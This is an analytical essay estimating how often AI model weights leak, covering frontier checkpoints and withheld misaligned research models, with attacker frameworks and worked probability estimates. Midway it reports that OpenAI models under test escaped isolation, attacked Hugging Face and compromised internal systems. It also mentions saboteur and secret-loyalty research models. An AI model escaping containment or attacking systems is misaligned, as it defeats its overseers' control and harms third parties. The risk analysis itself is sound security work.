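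Distillation could also become harder. The CISA advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, which makes the output less useful for training. If such measures work, some attackers' interest could shift back to stealing the weights.

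### Who would want a misaligned model?

Most misaligned research models have almost no commercial value, since they are usually open models made less useful. Suppose training such a model's adapter takes eight rented chips five hours, again at $3 per chip per hour. Someone with the training data could then make a replacement for $120, so they would have little reason to steal the original. Researchers have also published many similar models, including the 56 in *AuditBench*.

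Curiosity could still attract people. Hobbyists collect unusual models, and a paper that describes a model with a secret loyalty could prompt them to look for it. Their interest probably peaks when the paper is in the news, so a constant yearly rate would describe it poorly.

A thief might also want to embarrass the owner. A laboratory that has deliberately trained a deceptive model would find it hard to explain why in a few words, and a hostile activist could release the model with a misleading account of its purpose. This motive applies more to a famous AI company than to a university group with an identical model.

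Misuse is a stronger motive for stealing some models than others. Someone who wants a chatbot that never refuses a request can already find modified open models. The withheld attacker model in *DACE* is more valuable because its training made it good at getting past another model's safeguards.

The biggest exceptions are misaligned models built on private ones. Treutlein and colleagues, for example, trained a saboteur model from an internal variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A thief who copied its full weights, and not just an adapter, would have a powerful private model and might be able to train away the unwanted trait. Such a checkpoint therefore belongs with frontier weights in estimates of attacker interest.

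Low attacker interest reduces some kinds of leak more than others. It makes a targeted break-in unlikely, but extortion gangs often copy whole drives and look through them later, so they could take a research checkpoint without knowing what it was. An employee can also publish a folder by mistake regardless of outside interest, although interest affects whether anyone downloads the files before the owner notices.

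### RAND's classes of attacker

The framework in the 2024 RAND report is the most systematic attempt to match attackers with defences. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that can bring an attacker closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. The list is based on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

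| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in outdated software |
| Using other people's credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption behind a login |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the file |
| Methods specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
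| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The list includes distillation as well as checkpoint theft. Most publicly known cases needed only ordinary methods, such as stolen credentials, badly configured storage, access through vendors, and bribes. That may be because these methods are enough, or because victims are less likely to discover more advanced ones.

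RAND sorts attackers into five classes. The first covers amateurs, roughly one capable person with a few days and up to $1,000. The second covers professional hackers looking for easy targets, the third covers criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, and the fourth covers ordinary operations by leading state agencies. The fifth covers a top state's priority operations, with up to a thousand experts, several years and $1 billion. RAND assumes that each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

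The experts scored how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight methods scored 1 for the three lower classes but higher for at least one of the state classes. As many as 30 others might be feasible for a criminal group, an insider or someone less capable. The experts agreed more about the three lower classes than about states, and generally considered insiders a serious risk.

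A high score does not mean the weights are likely to be stolen, because an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and a complete theft may take several such steps. If a theft needed four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it would succeed about 6% of the time. A real attacker who fails at one step can often try another way, which raises the chance of theft.

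The scores are also for a victim with only basic security, like an average technology company. They describe a single operation, so turning them into a yearly rate would require knowing how many operations each class attempts. RAND says states seldom carry out operations of the most expensive kind, but most attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

RAND's five security levels correspond to the five attacker classes. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 a top state's priority operations. A developer at SL3 could therefore greatly reduce its risk from criminals but remain exposed to governments.

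AI may have blurred these classes since 2024. Anthropic reports that lone criminals using AI now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, an attacker went from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common this is. But if AI lets a professional hacker work like a criminal syndicate, defences that were adequate against that hacker in 2024 may no longer be enough.

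### Where developers say they stand

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant mainly to stop attackers without a state's resources, such as criminal groups. Its controls include requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and allowing only approved software on employees' computers. ASL-3 is closest to RAND's SL3, but SL3 is also meant to stop well-placed insiders, whom ASL-3 does not cover.

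Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's levels directly. In its 2025 versions, the recommended level ranges from SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, so they don't show what level Google has reached.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and uses controls such as multi-person approval. The company also screens staff and contractors and, by default, restricts what running models can send out. The framework doesn't assign OpenAI a RAND level or give results from its security tests.

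On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published another account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which mainly concerns containing models rather than keeping thieves out. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This should also obstruct a thief trying to send a checkpoint out of a training system. It helps less once a model is on sale, because customers need to reach the model online.

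The new measures came after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got past controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

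The incident is a reason not to rely on a written list of controls. The attacker was also of a kind that hardly appears in the older records, a model under test. Such a model may already be running inside the developer's network, and it may attack a system for reasons unrelated to what the contents are worth to a human thief.

Outside assessments give little evidence of how well the weights are protected. OpenAI has ISO 27001 certification, which covers how a company manages information security, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, which check whether a company's stated controls worked over a period. Ordinary software companies often have both, so neither is a reason to give an AI developer a lower leak rate than the companies in the source-code count. OpenAI also hires testers to attack its systems, and their results would be better evidence if the company published how far they got.

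Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a separate five-level scale for protecting know-how. They judge that most frontier developers might already be taking many of the measures at its lower levels. They think a normal company could achieve the third level, but that the top two might require government help, with measures such as government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Weights are easier to guard than know-how, so a developer could reach a higher level for its checkpoints. Still, it would be unwise to assume that any company can reliably keep out a determined state.

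### Hosts and university groups

Hosting companies such as Fireworks AI could also use RAND's framework, but their staff may not know which of thousands of private models need special protection.

OpenAI has proposed that governments require companies that host and run models to secure their systems. Customers can't easily secure these systems themselves because they depend on the host's controls. But they can ask whether one employee's credentials would give access to every customer's storage, and whether the host deletes old checkpoints.

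University groups are harder to assess because little has been published on how they guard private models. Many keep files on a shared computing cluster, where every member of a project may be able to read its folder and system administrators can usually read everything. Students join and leave every year, and they may keep their access after they stop working on the project. Requiring two people to approve each use of a checkpoint would be slow and annoying in a group of six, and few people would think a small adapter needed it.

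Such a group is probably close to SL1. That level of security may be reasonable when an outsider could rebuild the model for $120, but it would be a poor choice for a model built on private frontier weights. A developer that shares such a model with academics could require them to use it on the developer's own systems.

### Do interest and controls cancel out?

One might object that none of these adjustments is needed, because companies give more protection to what thieves are more likely to target. A frontier checkpoint would then attract more attacks than ordinary code but also be better protected, so it would leak at about the same rate.

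The objection is partly right. A past rate records what happened after attackers had chosen their targets and companies had responded. The ten companies in the source-code count were attractive to thieves and spent heavily on security, so their rate of 0.04 already includes both effects. An adjustment should cover only the difference between the checkpoint's owner and those companies:

new rate = past rate × (a / a₀) × (s / s₀)

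Here a₀ and s₀ are the number of attempts and the chance of success in the reference class. The danger of double counting comes from comparing the new case with something else, usually an average company. Some invented figures show how this happens:

| | Serious attempts per year | Chance that each succeeds | Thefts per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average company | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Company in the source-code count | 10 | 0.4% | 0.04 |
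| Frontier developer | 15 | 0.3% | 0.045 |

The source-code count gives a rate of 0.04. The right multipliers for the developer are then 1.5 for interest and 0.75 for controls, which give 0.045. Compared with an average company, the developer faces 15 times as many attempts, and each is 0.15 times as likely to succeed. Those multipliers apply to the average company's rate of 0.02, and they also give 0.045. An estimator who applies both of them to 0.04 instead gets 0.09, twice the right answer. Applying only the multiplier for controls to 0.04 gives 0.006, less than a seventh of the right answer.

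The same error can occur with RAND's feasibility scores, which already account for whether an attacker would be willing to use a method, given its cost and risk. Someone who turned the scores into a probability and then lowered it because thieves have little interest would count part of that reluctance twice.

Access controls should also be counted only once. The per-person formula for insiders already accounts for the length of the access list, so a developer that cuts its list from 5,000 people to 50 shouldn't have its estimated rate lowered a second time. Egress limits should be counted in the adjustment for file size.

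Controls may not keep up with attacker interest, though, because a company bases its security spending on what it would lose in a theft rather than on what a thief would gain. Meta had little to lose commercially from giving LLaMA to researchers, but thousands of people wanted it. Controls can also take longer to build than interest takes to grow. A start-up can become a target on the day it announces an impressive model, but hiring a security team and rebuilding its systems may take years.

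Access controls can also send attackers to other targets. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to distil the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. If thieves of weights behave similarly, some of the attacks that a developer deters by having better security than its rivals would move to those rivals, and the industry's total leak rate would fall by less than the developer's own.

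### How far to move the source-code rate

The multipliers below are judgments and apply to the rate at which outsiders steal source code. Each cell gives a central value, with a range in brackets. The multipliers for controls exclude the effect of egress limits but include the difference between losing one guarded file and losing any of a company's thousands of code projects.

| Checkpoint | Interest | Access controls |
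|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 1 (0.5 to 3) | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.7) |
| Hosted fine-tunes, per host | 0.5 (0.2 to 1) | 1 (0.7 to 2) |
| Misaligned research model on an open base | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.2) | 2 (1 to 5) |

For a frontier model, the central value for attacker interest is 1 because the source-code companies were already prime targets, and because states' extra interest is offset by most criminals having little use for weights. The top of the range suits a withheld model with unusual military value. The value for access controls is well below 1, mainly because far fewer people need to read weights than code. Developers' descriptions of their security are hard to check, so the value is not set lower.

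Multiplying the two lowest values for a frontier model gives 0.05, and multiplying the two highest gives 2.1. Both extremes are unlikely because the models attackers most want tend to get the strongest protection. Combining high interest with strong controls gives 3 × 0.1, or 0.3, the same as the central estimate. A range of about 0.1 to 1 is more sensible, with the upper end for a developer that has become well known faster than it has improved its security.

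The combined central value for a misaligned research model is 0.1, so outsiders will probably steal one much less often than they steal code from a large technology company. The discount doesn't apply to the chance that a colleague passes the model on or uploads it by mistake, which is probably the larger risk for most such models.

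## A worked estimate and how far it can be trusted

Multiplying the source-code leak rate by the factors for file size, attacker interest and access controls gives a leak rate for checkpoints. A sensible estimate combines that rate with frontier developers' own record, which is short and contains no confirmed theft of weights.

### Thirty firm-years without a confirmed theft

The record's length depends on which companies are included. In the table below, a company counts for a full year if it kept a large general-purpose model private for any part of that year, and 2026 counts as a complete year.

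| Company | Years assumed | Firm-years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2020 to 2026 | 7 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 2020 to 2026 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2021 to 2026 | 6 |
| xAI | 2023 to 2026 | 4 |
| ByteDance | 2023 to 2026 | 4 |
| Amazon | 2025 to 2026 | 2 |
| Total | | 30 |

The list omits Meta and Mistral because they published many of their models or gave them to outsiders. A stricter list that also left out ByteDance and Amazon would total 24 firm-years.

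No thefts in 30 firm-years doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r per firm-year, the chance of a clean record over N firm-years is exp(−rN). This chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well is:

r = 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 30 firm-years, it gives an upper limit of about 10% a year. With 24 firm-years, the limit would be 12.5%.

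The rule of three gives a ceiling, and the most likely rate may be far lower. A best guess needs a prior, which is a statement of what someone believed before seeing the record. A convenient way to write one is as an imaginary record of a thefts in b firm-years. If the real record then shows k thefts in N firm-years, the updated average rate is:

(a + k) / (b + N)

This is the gamma-Poisson rule. A gamma distribution describes the uncertainty about the rate of thefts, and a Poisson distribution describes how many thefts occur at a given rate. Applying the rule means adding the imaginary record to the real one.

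The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone who knows very little. For this problem it equals half a theft in zero firm-years, and it is useful because the answer doesn't depend on whether the rate is expressed as thefts per year or years per theft. The updated average is 0.5/30, or 1.7% a year. The uncertainty is wide, with an even chance that the rate is below 0.8% and a 5% chance that it is above 6.4%.

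Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary theft and one imaginary clean firm-year to the record, which gives 1/32, or 3.1%, almost twice the Jeffreys figure. When the real record contains no thefts, the numerator comes entirely from the prior, so the choice of prior strongly affects the estimate.

### Source code as the prior

The count of source-code thefts gives a prior for checkpoint leaks that is based on some evidence. Outsiders stole code four times in 100 firm-years at ten large technology companies, a rate of 4% per firm-year. Adding 30 firm-years without a theft lowers the rate only to 3.1% (4/130).

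The estimate moves so little because the record is short. At a true rate of 4%, there would still be a 30% chance of a clean record over 30 firm-years. The result also assumes that a firm-year at Adobe or Cisco is as informative about checkpoints as one at OpenAI, which is hard to believe. If each firm-year in the source-code count is given a quarter of the weight, the prior becomes one theft in 25 firm-years, and the updated rate is 1/55, or 1.8%. At a tenth of the weight, the updated rate is 0.4/40, or 1%.

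Giving the source-code record less weight allows for its weak relevance but doesn't correct for known differences between code and checkpoints. The multipliers correct for those differences. They have to be applied before the update, because frontier checkpoints' clean record already reflects their size and protection.

### How the errors multiply

Take a frontier developer that has egress limits but has not yet made them strict. A size multiplier of 0.6 is reasonable, since it lies between the central 0.3 for strict limits and the 0.9 to 1 for none. With the central values of 1 for interest and 0.3 for controls, the rate of theft by outsiders is:

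0.04 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.0072

The estimated rate is about 0.7% a year. Each of the three multipliers could be wrong by roughly a factor of three in either direction. If all three errors pointed the same way, the estimate would be off by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 19% a year.

Independent errors usually cancel to some extent. If each factor of three is a 95% range, k such factors combine to 3^√k, so three factors give 6.7 instead of 27. The source-code rate is also uncertain by about a factor of three, and including it raises the combined factor to 9, which gives a range of about 0.08% to 6.5%.

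Treating the errors in the multipliers as independent is probably too optimistic. Someone who trusts developers' descriptions of their security too much will set both the size and the controls multipliers too low, and the errors will compound.

Wide uncertainty also raises the average. The middle value is 0.7%, but the average is about 1.3% because the high possibilities lie much further above the middle than the low ones lie below it. A gamma prior with the same average and spread is equivalent to observing roughly 0.4 thefts in 30 firm-years. Adding the 30 firm-years actually observed, which had no thefts, gives 0.4 thefts in 60 firm-years, or 0.7% per firm-year. After this update, there is about a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 3%.

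A single confirmed theft would change the estimate much more than another year without one. It would raise the rate from 0.67% to 2.3% (1.4/60). Another year without a theft at any of the six companies would lower it only to 0.61%.

### Adding the other routes

The 0.7% covers theft by outsiders. In the broadest version of the source-code count, insiders and partners accounted for five cases and outsiders for seven. If the same proportion holds for checkpoints, insiders and partners add about 0.5 percentage points. Accidental publication should add very little for a developer that keeps its checkpoints well away from anything it shares. The total is about 1.2% a year, or 6% over five years.

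The insider figure is especially fragile. It assumes that 50 people have access and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading American developer worked with model weights in late 2024. At the same chance per person, 1,000 people would give almost 10% a year, which would make 30 firm-years with no known thefts unlikely. Either most developers have had much shorter access lists, or employees steal less often than assumed here, or some thefts are unknown.

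For a withheld misaligned research model, there is no direct record to start from. Nobody has counted the groups that hold such models, so the absence of known leaks can't be divided by anything. The source-code rate with the multipliers for a model on an open base gives:

0.04 × 1 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.004

The estimated chance of theft by outsiders is 0.4% a year, with a range from 0.04% to 4%. The other routes contribute more. Suppose each of 20 colleagues has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the model on during the year, and the group shares files from the same storage 20 times a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak each time. Each of these routes then adds 2%.

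| Route | Frontier checkpoint | Withheld misaligned research model |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.7% a year | 0.4% a year |
| Insiders and recipients | 0.5% | 2% |
| Accidental publication | Close to zero | 2% |
| Total | About 1.2% | About 4.4% |

On these figures, the research model is almost four times as likely to leak as the frontier model, although far fewer people want it. But nine-tenths of its total risk comes from the two 1 in 1,000 chances, which are assumptions. If both could be wrong by a factor of five, the total could be anywhere from just under 1% to about 24%.

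The group can also lower these numbers more easily than a frontier developer can. Sharing the model with nobody else and moving it to separate storage would remove most of the 4%. None of these figures apply to a model built on private frontier weights.

### Estimates built from the steps of an attack

Another way to estimate a theft rate is to list the steps an attacker must complete, give each a probability, and multiply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, but not for theft of model weights.

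Their most detailed example is a criminal group of about ten people attacking a business with 75 to 250 employees. The group steals the business's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and used security companies' reports, past cases and an expert's review to set a starting probability for each step. The table shows their figures for an attacker without useful help from AI. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

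| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in through a known flaw | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
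| All eight steps | 0.2% | 8% | 47% |

The last row gives the product of each column. Including the 80% chance that the encryption works lowers the central figure from 8% to 6.4%, which is the paper's result. The whole attack usually fails even though most of its steps look likely to succeed.

In the last row, the high value is more than 250 times the low value. The low and high values for each step are meant as 5th and 95th percentiles, and all eight steps are very unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. But the table shows that breaking an attack into steps spreads the uncertainty found in the other method over more numbers rather than removing it.

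To estimate how AI would change these figures, Murray and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They did this for AI systems of increasing ability, measured by the hardest hacking task each system could complete. After an online discussion led by experienced forecasters, they answered again.

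The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of each step. Some of the difference arises because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, but the starting figures were also uncertain. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts each criminal group makes in a year in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. For checkpoints, too, the number of serious attempts is probably harder to estimate than the chance that one succeeds.

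The 8% figure doesn't apply to a frontier developer, because it describes a small business with limited security and a flaw the attackers have already found. A rough estimate for checkpoints can instead use the figures for breaches at AI companies, multiplying the yearly rate of breaches by the share that reach the weights and the chance that the intruder gets a full copy out.

The share that reach the weights could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%, so take 5%. For getting a copy out, take 60%, the same figure as the size multiplier. If breaches occur at the 8.4% a year that the Cyentia Institute estimates for the information sector, the result is:

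0.084 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0025

The estimate is about 0.25% a year. But OpenAI and Anthropic together had four publicly known incidents from 2023 to 2026, or 0.5 per firm-year. Using that rate instead gives 1.5% a year, which is probably too high because some of those incidents involved vendors that had no route to the weights.

The 0.7% estimate from source-code leaks lies between these two results. This is mildly reassuring because the breach figures come from different cases. But it doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because both methods use the same judgment about file size, and a different choice within the 1% to 20% range could have moved the source-code estimate well away from 0.7%.

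### Published forecasts

A few forecasters have directly estimated the chance that model weights will be stolen or leaked. The oldest forecast concerns OPT-175B, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in 2022, the year before LLaMA. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), a question on a public forecasting website, 57 people gave a median chance of 1% that the model would leak by the start of 2023. It did not leak, but one correct forecast is almost no evidence of whether 1% was the right rate. Two months after the question closed, LLaMA leaked within about a week of a similar release.

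Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asked whether the weights of any AI system from a frontier lab would be stolen or leaked before 2030. The median forecast appears to have been 65%, but only six people had answered. Spread over six developers and five years, 65% implies a rate of 3.5% per firm-year. The estimate of 1.2% implies a 30% chance over the same 30 firm-years. Part of the gap exists because the question also covers a lab's smaller models and any it shares with outsiders.

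Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* concerns the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, 14 forecasters put a 7% chance on confirmation by the end of the year that the models had taken any of OpenAI's weights. Such a finding would end the clean record, though a model rather than a person would have taken the weights.

Security specialists seem to worry most about governments. In Dean's forecast, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He takes this as a sign that current security is far from adequate against states. People who attend AI security workshops may be more worried than other specialists, but they also know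 more about how AI companies work.

Even good security can fail against persistent attackers. He counts a developer as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal its weights within two months. If a state made one independent attempt every two months, a developer that only just met this standard would have a 26% chance of losing its weights within a year. The 1.2% figure is therefore much too low for anyone who expects several determined state operations against each developer.

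### If some thefts went unnoticed

The count of zero confirmed thefts is only a minimum, since thieves and victims may both keep quiet. If developers discover and disclose a quarter of thefts, 30 firm-years of observation are equivalent to only 7.5. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.4 thefts per firm-year, and the Jeffreys average rises from 1.7% to 6.7%, so the direct record alone would rule out very little.

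The combined estimate changes less because it also relies on the source-code count, and the same allowance for quiet thefts raises that count only from 0.04 to 0.07. Correcting both records raises the estimated rate of theft by outsiders from 0.7% to 1.6%.

The reply to the objection is therefore to separate two rates. The 0.7% is roughly the rate of thefts that the public would learn about, and 1.6% is a rate for all thefts if a quarter of them come to light. A developer worried about covert theft by an intelligence service needs the second figure, while a research group worried about its model appearing on a public website can use a rate of the first kind.

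### If one campaign hits several developers

The calculations also treat each firm-year as independent, but Lapsus$ stole code from two of the companies in the source-code count within a month of each other, and three companies traced losses to Fireworks AI. Frontier developers share many suppliers and enemies, so several could have models stolen at around the same time.

If campaigns hit several developers at once, the clean record contains less information than 30 separate firm-years would. In the extreme case where every campaign hit all the developers, it would be worth only about seven observations, one for each calendar year it covers. Adding seven clean firm-years instead of 30 to the prior gives 0.4/37, or 1.1%, for theft by outsiders.

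At 1.2% a year each, six developers can expect a total of 0.072 leaks a year, whether or not the leaks are independent. If they are, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 7%. If each campaign instead takes weights from three developers, the chance falls to 2.4%, but a year with a campaign has three leaks. A single developer can still use its own 1.2% average, while a government concerned with the whole industry needs to consider both the chance of a year with leaks and the number of leaks in such a year.

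After the first theft of a checkpoint, other developers should immediately raise their estimates of their own risk, particularly if they share a supplier with the victim, because the attackers may already be in their systems.

### If attacks are becoming more common

Most of the evidence comes from before 2026, and attackers now have much better tools. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers combined software designed for testing an organisation's defences with cheap, capable open models or with access to other models from illegal resellers.

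The rise seems to have become visible quickly. Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had seen software makers fixing far more flaws than before, but not yet a matching rise in attackers exploiting them.

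NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attacks that had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. This suggests that the number of attempts has risen more clearly than the chance that an attempt succeeds against a well-defended company. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is also unlikely to change what attackers want, so more attempts by criminals looking for customer data may add little to the risk for a checkpoint.

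The agency gave no figure for the rise, so the adjustment is a guess. If serious attempts on frontier developers doubled and nothing else changed, the rate of theft by outsiders would double from 0.7% to 1.3%. A more cautious method gives recent years more weight. If each year counts half as much as the year after it, the 30 firm-years shrink to about 11, and the rate rises to 1%.

Neither adjustment allows for a large jump in attackers' skill. In Murray and colleagues' models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of nine scenarios. The exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by leading states. For those scenarios, the estimates came from a language model simulating experts, and its estimates tended to be more cautious than those of the human experts. Public models have become much better at hacking since then, so these results probably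 understate the effect today. The paper also left out improvements in defence, and AI now also helps companies find and fix flaws faster.

The best reply to this objection is to give the estimate an expiry date. In another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026), the NCSC argued that progress in frontier models has changed the risk for every organisation. A figure based mainly on data from 2016 to 2025 is a reasonable starting point for 2027 but a poor one for 2030. Anyone using it should recalculate it after each confirmed theft, and at least once a year.

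### Is a rough number better than none?

With this much uncertainty, someone could reasonably refuse to give a number. A figure such as 1.2% looks more exact than it is, and people may repeat it without its range. It can also influence later estimates. Murray and colleagues worry that experts who reviewed their finished models may have shifted their own estimates towards the numbers already in them.

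Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact results, but they publish the numbers because specific figures let experts find where they disagree. Two people who both call the risk of theft "serious" may be imagining 1% a year and 20% a year. Once they write down the number of attempts, the length of the access list and the chance of catching a large transfer, they can see which figure they disagree on and perhaps measure it.

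A developer that waits for better data before estimating the risk of theft still has to decide how much to spend on security, and its budget will imply some view of that risk. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early, which can lock in measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence, which can leave society exposed. For checkpoints, conclusive evidence would mean several confirmed thefts.

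A rough estimate is good enough when the decision would be the same across its whole range. A research group can move a withheld model to separate storage in an afternoon, which is worth doing whether the yearly chance of a leak is 1% or 24%. But the estimate is too rough to show that one frontier developer, at 0.7%, is safer than another at 1.5%, or that a developer has met a legal limit of 1%.
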